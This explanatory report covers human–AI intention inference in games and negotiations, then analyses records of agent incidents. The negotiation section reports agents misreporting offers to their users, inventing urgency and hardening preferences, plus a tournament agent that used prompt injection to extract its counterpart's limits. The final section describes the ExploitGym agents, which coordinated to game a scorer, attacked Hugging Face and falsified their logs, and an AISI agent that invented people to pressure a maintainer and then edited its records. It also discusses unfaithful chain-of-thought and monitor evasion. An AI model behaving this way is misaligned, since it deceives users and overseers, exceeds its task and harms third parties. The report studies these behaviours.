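People took similar literal risks with all three partners but failed about twice as often with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out 39% of the possibilities across the whole hand, slightly more than the 36% or so for each of the others. But 44% of the cards Outer pointed out could be played immediately, compared with 57% to 59% for the other two. An agent that tries to give its partner as much information as possible may therefore be less helpful than one that considers what its partner will do with the information.

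Two participants made 53% of the human plays, but the result doesn't seem to depend on them. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger convention gap with Full.

This still doesn't show that people understood what the agents intended. If a partner mostly points out playable cards, someone can do well by playing the card it pointed out last. With Full as the partner, this rule would have failed 17.2% of the time, not much higher than the 14.4% failure rate of the cards people chose. Between human partners, the rule would have failed 26.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the cards people chose. So human partners were using something much subtler than the rule, but people playing with Full may not have been.

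People may also have inferred too much from their AI partners. When people played cards that no hint had pointed out, the literal failure probability was similar with AI partners (72%) and human partners (69%), but 84% of these plays failed with AI partners and only 22% with human ones. Perhaps people assumed that the agents followed human conventions about which cards need no hint. The recordings don't show whether they did, and such plays made up only 5% of the total. A customer could make a similar mistake by reading meaning into a late reply from an AI agent.

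AI agents can also develop conventions among themselves. Fukushima and colleagues tested agents trained in five stages to infer more and more from each other's actions, and the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. But the researchers note that agents trained only with copies of themselves often do badly with independently trained partners. Two buying agents from one developer might therefore do well in tests with each other but confuse everyone else.

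### Telling the partner

An alternative to this guessing is for the agent to display what it has inferred or what it intends. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested displaying the agent's inferences in a game where a person walks to one of several workstations and an agent has to bring the right tool. The agent infers which station the person is going to from the person's steps. The pair scores higher if it takes fewer steps.

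The analysis included 279 people. Some could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and some never could. The display made no detectable difference to the number of steps (p = 0.97) or the time taken (p = 0.93). Because the group averages were so close and there were so many participants, the display is unlikely to have a large benefit.

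According to the paper's subtitle, sharing the agent's beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the evidence for this is weak. Satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The claim rests on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one researcher checked. In these comments, 49% of people who always saw the display described trying to influence the agent, and 36% of those who never saw it said they were confused. This suggests that the display changed how people thought about the task, but it doesn't show that they found the agent a better partner.

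*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) provides better evidence that seeing an agent's intentions changes how people perceive it. Sixty people played the cooking game Overcooked with an AI agent. Half of them could see the agent's distal, proximal and motor intentions on the screen, the three levels that Pacherie distinguished. These participants trusted the agent more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019), but their scores were not significantly better (p = 0.37).

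They also pressed fewer keys, which suggests they left more of the work to the agent. But across all participants, those who did more themselves tended to score higher, and those who thought the agent contributed more tended to score lower. A display that increases trust without improving results could therefore lead people to rely too much on a weak partner.

Studies with robots have found the same pattern. Amitai and colleagues describe an experiment by Pérez-D'Arpino and others in which sharing intentions increased trust and perceived collaboration but didn't significantly improve performance. In a study by Mannem and others, people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, although the questions had no measurable effect on their work.

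### Why it made so little difference

Displays take attention, and Amitai and colleagues suggest that this one may have overloaded people at critical moments. The questionnaires don't directly support this, because people who saw the display reported about the same mental effort as those who didn't. But participants filled in the questionnaires after the game and may not have remembered a few hectic seconds.

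A more basic reason is that the display often showed people little they couldn't work out themselves. The agent in the workstation game multiplied a station's probability by 0.05 whenever the person moved away from it, and set off once one station's probability passed 95%. With four stations, two steps towards one and away from the other three raise its probability from 25% to over 99%, and the person can then see from the agent's movement that it has guessed. Each person also played every layout three times, so they could learn by trial and error.

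Information improves performance only when it changes a decision for the better. Suppose the agent guesses wrong in 20% of rounds, and in three-quarters of those the person can already tell from its movements. A display of the agent's guess then helps in only 5% of rounds. If each correction saves four steps, the average saving is 0.2 steps per round, which would be hard to detect, and distraction could easily cancel it.

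The problem in the kitchen game may have been that coordination was poorly rewarded. A participant who can earn more by making soup alone gains little from knowing exactly where the other cook is going. By contrast, predictions helped in the experiment by Liu and colleagues because the robot used them to choose a different task, and the person didn't have to do anything with them.

Telling a partner what the agent thinks they want should help more when a wrong guess would do serious harm and the partner would not otherwise notice it. If a buying agent writes "I understand that you care more about early payment than about price", the supplier can correct a mistake before the agent makes an offer. The supplier has no movements to watch, so he might not otherwise learn about the mistake until the deal had gone wrong. Unlike the partners in these games, though, he may have a reason not to answer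 honestly.

### From small games to open-ended work

Small games make it possible to measure how well people and AI agents infer each other's intentions, because the researcher knows the goal, can give hundreds of people the same problem, and can assign them to different agents at random. The results are good evidence about cause and effect within the game, but much weaker evidence about how often people and agents misunderstand each other at work.

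The games come with a short list of possible goals. A participant who is right 58% of the time has only two to choose from. A manager who asks an agent to "tidy up" a report may want it shorter, more formal or free of a claim that embarrasses the firm, but the agent isn't given a list of these possibilities. An agent that is excellent at choosing between two gems could fail at this task because it never considers what the manager wants.

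Mistakes also become visible quickly in a game, because a misplayed card or a collision follows within seconds, so both sides can adjust. If an agent at work wrongly infers that speed matters more than accuracy, people may thank it for weeks before anyone finds the errors.

Real work is easier in other ways, because colleagues can usually ask questions, look at old messages and learn each other's habits. Most of these games forbid conversation and last an hour or less. Yu and colleagues warn that people's ability to infer an agent's goals may change with long exposure. The error rate in the workplace could therefore be higher or lower than in the game.

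A more realistic test could still compare guesses with known aims. Researchers could give each person a private written aim for a week-long project, such as impressing a particular client, and have an agent help. Every day, the agent would record what it thought the person wanted and how sure it was, and the person would do the same for the agent. The researchers could then check these guesses against the written aims and the agent's instructions, and check separately whether each side's work fitted its guesses.

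## Experiments with AI agents that negotiate

Partners in a kitchen or a card game usually benefit when each can tell what the other is aiming for, but this is only partly true for negotiators. A buyer would like to know the lowest price a supplier would accept, but she would rather he didn't know the highest price she would pay. If he wrongly thinks she is about to walk away, his mistake may save her money. But if she cares more about delivery than price, he can't offer her a good trade until he realises it. A skilled negotiator therefore tries to reveal some things and hide others, often in the same message.

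### The delegate as a third link

If the buyer sends an AI agent to bargain for her, the agent has to understand what she wants and act on it, and the supplier has to interpret what the agent does. This adds a step at which her intention can be lost. In the earlier example, where each step preserved a friendly or hostile intention 80% of the time, an observer two steps away was right 68% of the time. With three steps the figure is 61%. With four, if the supplier also relies on an agent to report back to him, it is 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

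Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes an agent that failed to act on its user's intention. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sold for $1,000, but the agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. A seller could reasonably conclude that the buyer was willing to pay $900, though only the agent was. The same article reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. One case doesn't show how often agents overspend, but it shows that a misunderstood instruction can cost a buyer far more than having a slightly weaker negotiator.

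The agent also has to report back to the buyer. She may know the supplier only through what it tells her, so if it describes him as stubborn, she will probably think he is.

### Agents with a user to answer to

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens in both directions when a user stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations using eight language models and seven games, including selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies. In each negotiation, the same model played both agents.

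In half of the negotiations, each agent had a written description of a user's preferences but no user to consult. In the other half, one agent had a user, played by another language model. This agent had to ask the user about their preferences, could consult them between offers, and needed their consent to close a deal. The user saw only the agent's private messages, not the negotiation.

The agent with a user earned 13.7% more on average than the agent without one. It made 5.0 offers per negotiation compared with 2.9, and made smaller concessions each time. The gains were largest in haggling over one price (36%) and splitting a sum of money (26%). In these games, any extra dollar one side earns comes from the other, so the advantage might disappear if both agents had users.

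The researchers also used a language model to check the transcripts for misbehaviour. In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent misled or wrongly pressured its own user at least once. Most often it misreported the negotiation (13.0%), either by contradicting what had happened, such as saying the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48, or by leaving out an important alternative. Agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't (3.3%) and invented reasons to hurry (2.5%).

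In one sale, an agent urged its user to accept the current offer because the seller refused to go any lower, though the seller had never said so. The user would form a false belief about the seller's intentions, and careful reading could not have corrected it because the agent was the user's only source.

Agents also misbehaved towards the other side more often when they had a user, in 5.5% of negotiations compared with 2.6% without one. Most of this misbehaviour was inaccurate statements about the state of the negotiation, which rose from 1.7% to 3.6%. Invented urgency rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Proposals outside the scope of the game rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

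Pan and colleagues also measured how often an agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit, which they call preference hardening. The rate rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". A supplier who heard this would think the buyer was inflexible, even though she had specifically asked her agent not to be.

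The researchers added two more conditions to find out which part of the user's involvement mattered. A passive user answered every message with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". An opening-only user gave real guidance before the first offer and then became passive.

| User | Change in earnings | Misbehaved towards own user | Misbehaved towards other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | not possible | 2.6% |
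| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Earnings rose only when the user contributed something, but much of the misbehaviour occurred even without a contribution. One agent told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

The 14.3% figure for agents misreporting to their own users is a rate rather than an increase, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. The rate ranges from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and without Claude Haiku 4.5 the average is about 9%. Another version of GPT-5.6 judged the transcripts, and it may have favoured the two agents with the lowest rates, which were also versions of GPT-5.6.

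Comparing how agents behaved towards the other side is more informative, since every agent had another side to mislead. Negotiations were longer when the agent had a user, which gave it more opportunities to go wrong, but this accounted for only about a third of the difference. Some of the rest may come from how agents learned which preferences to negotiate for. An agent without a user could read them in its instructions, while an agent with a user had to work them out from a conversation.

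Misbehaviour had almost no correlation with earnings, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a failure than as a tactic. This description fits the effects of the misbehaviour but doesn't establish what the agents were trying to do, because an agent can lie to earn more and fail.

For a firm that uses a buying agent, the misreporting matters most when a manager has to approve a deal. If she approves a summary that leaves out a better alternative, her approval is poor evidence that the deal is what she wanted. Software could attach the other side's actual offers to every request for approval, so that she wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of them.

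### Simulated people and real people

The users in this experiment were language models, and people might have had a different effect. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conversations with both language models and people as users. In 2,000 of them, a language model played the human as well as the AI agent. Then 290 people took the human's role.

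In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product didn't suit the customer. The researchers varied five attributes of the agent: its warmth, its expertise, how readily it adapted to the other side, how much it considered the other side's beliefs and intentions, and its transparency. A transparent agent occasionally showed the other side its internal reasoning.

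Only one of the two job negotiations gave the two sides anything to trade. In the high-stakes version, the candidate and the manager had exactly opposite interests, so every point one gained, the other lost. In the low-stakes version, the candidate cared only a third as much about the starting date as the manager did. Moving the date from June to August took 800 points from the candidate and gave the manager 2,400. If the manager then added $5,000 to the salary, which moved 1,500 points from the manager to the candidate, the candidate ended up 700 points ahead and the manager 900.

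With real people, transparency about the agent's reasoning was associated with lower negotiation scores in the high-stakes version and higher scores in the low-stakes version. This is plausibly because seeing a negotiator's reasoning helps both sides when it reveals a possible trade, but shows only how far one side can push the other when there is nothing to trade. In both versions, people who could see the agent's reasoning rated it as less truthful and felt they had achieved less.

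Results with real people differed from those in the simulations. In the simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality mattered most and the agent's attributes had little effect. With real candidates, the agent's attributes mattered more, especially transparency. In the scenario with the unsuitable product, the effect of transparency reversed almost completely. It lowered the ratings for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit when a model played the customer, and raised them when a person did.

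A language model produced those ratings from the transcripts. The customers disagreed and thought the transparent agent was less truthful. Both judgments could be right in a sense. An agent that visibly considers whether to mention a product's drawbacks reveals more of the truth than one that keeps quiet, but it also shows the customer that it considered hiding something.

Warmth caused a similar disagreement in a scenario where the agent concealed its professional interests. It improved the language model's ratings of the conversation but made people think the agent was less truthful.

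The individual results are uncertain because only 58 people took part in each scenario, the method estimates the relative strength of effects without testing whether each could be due to chance, and all the agents ran on one family of models. The weak effect of personality among real people may also reflect who took part, since 265 of the 290 scored high on agreeableness. Simulated people are instructed to be agreeable or disagreeable and may exaggerate the trait. Cohen and colleagues cite Cui and others' replication of 156 psychology experiments, in which language models reproduced most of the main effects but at two to three times their original size.

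Even so, the study is a good reason not to replace human observers with models when a researcher wants to measure the observers' perception. A model can replace the person who takes part, the person who judges, or both, and in this study each replacement changed the result. Simulations can still help researchers choose which few conditions to test with people.

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the passive simulated user sent only a stock reply, as a busy manager easily could. The finding that agents misreport to such a user is therefore more likely to hold with real people than the 13.7% gain in earnings, which depends on what an involved user says.

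### When only the label changes

People may also treat a negotiator differently because they know it is an AI, regardless of how it behaves. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behaviour. All 2,234 participants were people, but the software labelled some of them "AI" on the other players' screens. Players couldn't see their own label.

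Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each group played ten rounds, and each player received the money from one of them, chosen at random. In groups that contained both labels, the results were:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
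| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Most of this difference (71%) came from worse terms in the agreements they joined, and the rest came from being left out of agreements more often. They earned less even when all three players agreed, so checking only whether they were part of the deal would miss most of the difference.

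The difference was visible from the first offer. When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, their first offer gave the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4 on average. Players labelled AI made nearly the same distinction, which makes sense because they didn't know their own label.

The label seems mainly to have moved money from one player to another. When everyone in a group had the same label, players earned £0.81 per round if it was "human" and £0.77 if it was "AI", a much smaller difference than in mixed groups. The gap in mixed groups was larger when two of the three players were labelled human. It did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, although participants had by then seen plenty of each other's behaviour.

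The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as acting for itself (£0.16 per round) or on behalf of a person (£0.15), though the experiment couldn't rule out a modest effect of the description. These results give a firm little reason to expect suppliers to treat its AI agent as they would treat its staff, even though the money is the firm's in both cases.

People made every move under the same rules, so the behaviour of real AI systems can't explain the gap. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that perception alone can change the outcome of a negotiation. It is less clear what the participants inferred. They may have expected an AI to accept a smaller share, which would be a mistaken prediction of its intentions. Or they may have thought an AI deserved less, in which case they could have predicted its behaviour perfectly and still offered it less. An agent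 could correct the first belief by rejecting low offers early, but this might not change the second.

Godazgar and colleagues cite other studies in which the effect of the label was smaller or undetectable, for example when AI agents acted fairly. Their players could communicate only by proposing and accepting splits, so they could not explain themselves. An agent that could explain its proposals might lose less.

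### A tournament for agents

Most of what researchers know about how agents bargain with each other at scale comes from a competition that MIT ran in February 2025. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions participants had written. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that participants came from over 40 countries and that their agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

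Warmer agents did better on every main measure, including whether they reached a deal, how much they earned and how satisfied the other agent said it was. Many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end up without one.

Warm agents expressed more gratitude, used more positive language and asked more questions, and all three were strongly associated with reaching deals and with better results. Questions are the most relevant to inferring intentions, since they are the simplest way to learn what the other side wants. Warmth was not assigned at random, so these associations may not be causal. Participants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

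Language models gave the satisfaction ratings by answering questions about how a negotiation had gone, and the study by Cohen and colleagues shows how far such ratings can differ from people's. The results for deals and earnings don't have this weakness.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterpart reveal what it might offer, rather than trying to infer the counterpart's limits. Prompt injection means putting text into a message that another language model will treat as an instruction. If the counterpart then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" A person would probably recognise the injected request as improper, but a language model, which developers train to follow instructions, may comply and reveal what its user wanted it to hide.

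The tactic left agents on the other side very dissatisfied. It ranked in the bottom 12% on this measure, which hurt its overall position. Each negotiation in the tournament was a single encounter. Outside a competition, the importance of this dissatisfaction would depend on whether the two sides meet again.

The overall winner prepared more conventionally. Before negotiating, it reasoned in writing about its goals, its limits and what the other side might want, and it was instructed to keep this reasoning secret. Among all agents, it ranked in the top 1% for creating joint value and second for counterpart satisfaction. Its counterparts were therefore satisfied without seeing how it reached its offers. This fits the finding that people trusted an agent less when they saw its reasoning, although the winner's counterparts were other AI agents.

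### Finding out what the other side wants

Joint gains usually depend on learning what the other side cares about. Suppose two campers have to divide four packs of water and four of firewood. One values each pack of water at 5 points and each pack of firewood at 3, and the other values them the opposite way. If they split everything equally, each gets 16 points. If each takes all four packs of the item they value more, each gets 20.

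Agents with a user made no significant gains in the two games of this kind that Pan and colleagues used, although they gained a great deal when haggling over a single price. This suggests that an involved user makes an agent bargain harder without making it better at discovering good trades. The user may even make it worse at this if the agent calls every preference non-negotiable, since the other side then can't tell which ones matter most.

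*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four language models in negotiations that varied in market information and balance of power. People adapted to the situation and inferred their opponent's position and strategy. The models tended to start at one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and aim for a fixed point, regardless of their bargaining power. A supplier facing such an agent could learn little from its firmness, because it would have been just as firm if its alternatives were worse.

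Shah and colleagues also report that better models did not negotiate better. They tested four models that are now at least a year old, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The winning agent in the MIT tournament was explicitly told to work out its counterpart's likely priorities, which suggests that instructions can also make a large difference.

Results alone can mislead about how well a negotiator understands the other side. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and programs that reason by Bayes' rule in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian programs gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. In the camping example, both campers could reach the best division without any insight into each other, by insisting on what they wanted most and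 giving up the rest.

A better test would be to ask each agent during the negotiation to rank the other side's priorities, then check whether its next offer fits that ranking. A firm could do the same with its buying agent. In these games the researcher assigns the priorities, so she can also score the ranking against the payoff table.

### How people differ from agents as counterparts

An agent that does well against other agents may do worse against people. Warmth helped agents reach deals with each other, but in at least one scenario it made people suspicious. Prompt injection can extract secrets from a language model but would probably just annoy a human negotiator. People may also offer an agent less because it is labelled as an AI, and a tournament between agents can't measure that effect.

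People may also interpret an agent better than other agents do, because they can notice that its tone doesn't match its offers, call the firm to ask what it wants, or remember how the last deal went. The negotiations in these experiments were mostly single encounters between strangers, which removed much of this advantage. A firm that wants to know how suppliers will interpret its agent should therefore test it with some of the people who will deal with it. Good results against other agents are useful mainly if the suppliers also use agents.

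### Agents built on the same model

When both firms use agents built on the same model, each agent might understand the other unusually well. It could interpret a message by considering what it would have meant by the same words, and it would often be right. The programming students similarly assumed that their partners used AI as they did, which was accurate only when the partners were alike.

However, two agents with the same model still have different users. The most valuable things to know in a negotiation are the other side's limits and priorities, and these come from the user's instructions, which the agents don't share. An agent that assumes its counterpart has the same priorities would miss the trade in the camping example.

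A shared model may also lead both agents to make the same mistake. Suppose that two firms agree on delivery "by the end of next week", both meaning Friday, and that an agent understands this correctly 90% of the time and otherwise takes it to mean Sunday:

| | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Identical errors | 90% | 0% | 10% |

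The agents with identical errors are more often both right, and they never disagree, so they would look better in most tests. But they also sign ten times as many contracts that neither firm wanted, with no disagreement to alert anyone. Real agents would fall somewhere between these two cases, so smooth negotiations between similar agents are weak evidence that either agent has understood its user.

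The experiments so far don't show which effect is larger. Pan and colleagues always used the same model on both sides, so their results can't be compared with those of mixed pairs. In the MIT competition, OpenAI provided access to the models, so the agents probably differed much more in their instructions than in their underlying models. Warm agents could have succeeded partly because of how one developer's models respond to politeness.

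*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable design, in which language agents negotiate business-school cases with copies of themselves, with other models and with people. To separate understanding from shared error, a researcher could give the agents randomly chosen priorities and ask each to identify the other's. If agents identify the priorities of their own copies more accurately than those of other models, they understand their copies better. If they only reach agreement faster with their copies, the researcher would next need to check whether the users on both sides recognise the deal as what they asked for.

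## Records of AI agents at work: reading motives after the fact

When an AI agent does something nobody asked for, investigators usually have much more evidence than people have about each other. They can read a log of its actions, its messages to other agents and often the reasoning text it wrote before acting. If the developer has kept the model, they can also put it back in the same situation and change one detail. But they have no independent record of the agent's intention. The reasoning text comes closest, but the agent wrote it, so it is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

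### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

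Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had been doing and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

The agents might have attacked Hugging Face to find answers to their tasks, or to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Much of what they did fits both explanations. For example, an agent that downloads a private dataset could be looking for a solution or for signs of how earlier attempts were scored.

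In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI similarly says in its technical report that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer.

### Answers they already had

The main reason to doubt that the agents wanted answers is that, within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

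An observer who knew how the scoring really worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have struggled to explain why they kept searching. Inverse planning fails when the observer assumes the actor has the same information.

Some agents avoided the answers. They called an agent "poisoned" once the flag had appeared in its transcript, because they expected the scorer to notice, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Suppose that agents trying to fool the scorer would give such a warning 60% of the time, and agents looking for answers only 5% of the time. A warning would then multiply by 12 the odds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than looking for answers, while a downloaded dataset would barely change those odds.

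However, an agent that already had the flag might still want a legitimate solution, one that gets the flag using the specified weakness and that the scorer the agents imagined would have accepted. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. Many were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to search for a legitimate solution.

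The history of the message board also supports METR's conclusion. Before the attack, most activity there went into joint projects to make cheating look legitimate, and the attack grew out of one of these projects. Activity fell after the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer. This drop is weaker evidence, because many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time.

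### How sure METR could be

METR also used AI agents to label the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
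| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these counts hardly help decide between them. The AI system also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent could want the records to learn about the scorer, and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The 60% is therefore much weaker evidence than the fact that the agents already had the flags.

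All 100 agents also joined an attack that others had started, perhaps for different reasons. METR traces the interest in Hugging Face to an agent that had noticed a dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark and thought it might be useful. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. Asking whether these agents wanted answers or information about the scorer may assume they had more of a plan than they did.

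GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it. As with two negotiators built on the same model, such an observer and the agent it observes may agree only because they share a mistake.

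The logs weren't entirely reliable either. METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but they might have missed more careful attempts.

### Knowing that something is out of bounds

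An agent can knowingly break a rule without wanting to hurt anyone. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended. One decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, but ethical concerns rarely made much difference to what agents did. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

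The agents tried to hide things, but mostly from the scorer and automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". So there is good evidence that many agents knowingly exceeded their task, but little evidence that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

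The attack was just as serious for Hugging Face whatever the agent's motive, but the motive affects how a developer might prevent another one. Removing impossible tasks could help with agents that attack other systems to pass a test, but it would not stop an agent that wanted to cause damage.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they don't represent 19 separate decisions to misbehave.

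Investigators can classify an action as unsanctioned just by comparing it with what the test allowed, but to establish a motive they also need to know what the agent believed. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they thought they were in a fictional scenario. Its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the targets as "in practice, real people and organisations", which does not specify what the agents believed them to be.

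In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. We can tell from the log alone that this was outside the task, and it is hard to see why an agent would invent supporters unless it meant to mislead the maintainer.

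It is less clear whether the agent meant to mislead a real person. A trainee who lies to a colleague playing a customer in a role-play means to fool the customer, but not the colleague. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its intention was closer to the trainee's, though the maintainer was at risk either way. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* uses the phrase "a heap of deception" in its headline, which fairly describes the behaviour but doesn't establish what the agent believed.

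AISI had not specifically told the agents not to use the open internet or manipulate people, whereas the ExploitGym agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness. The case that agents knowingly broke a rule is therefore stronger for the Hugging Face attack. In some of the AISI runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is at most part of the explanation.

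### Whether to believe the reasoning text

Much of the evidence about AI agents' motives comes from their reasoning text, also called chain of thought. Investigators can treat this text as testimony, but it may leave out the reasons that mattered most.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how often models acknowledge in their reasoning what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged this in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

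In a further experiment, a model trained in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong but rewarded answer learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, however, it mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time.

On these figures, an agent's silence about a motive is weak evidence that the motive was absent. Suppose that a consideration influences half of all agents, that a quarter of those mention it, and that no other agents do. An agent that doesn't mention it still has a 43% chance of having been influenced. For the same reason, METR's finding that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people is some evidence that they had no such aim, but much weaker evidence than if agents reliably wrote down everything that influenced them.

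These models are now old, and following a hint takes very little thought. A model planning a long attack may have to write down its plan to carry it out. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had much more difficulty hiding their reasoning when a task was hard enough to require it. The ExploitGym agents worked on such problems for days, so their reasoning probably reveals more than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

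There are other reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. It was often incriminating, and it matched what they did. For example, agents wrote that they feared the scorer and then warned each other away from the flags. They also seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, which would have given them less reason to misrepresent their motives in it. METR searched for attempts to fool the scorer through the reasoning text and found none. Outsiders can check only part of this, since OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish just thirty verbatim extracts.

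This source of evidence may also become less useful. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for its newer model GPT-6 Astra.

### Running it again

Rerunning the agents under changed conditions would test their motives better. For example, OpenAI could have told a new group of agents, truthfully, that the scorer would check only the flag. Agents that just wanted to pass would then submit the flag and stop. If the new agents still went after Hugging Face's datasets, they must have had some other reason.

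METR couldn't run such a test because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it took away one of the main advantages of investigating software, the ability to rerun it. A rerun would not have been conclusive anyway, because the agents influenced each other, so one group might attack and another might not, and some might recognise that they were in a test.

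Investigators could also examine whether a motive came from training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Wanting to pass can't easily explain this, but training might, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. An agent's assigned goal was to break into a program in a particular way, and its stated plan was often to fool the scorer. Its training may also have given it a tendency to help other agents, whether or not this served either purpose.

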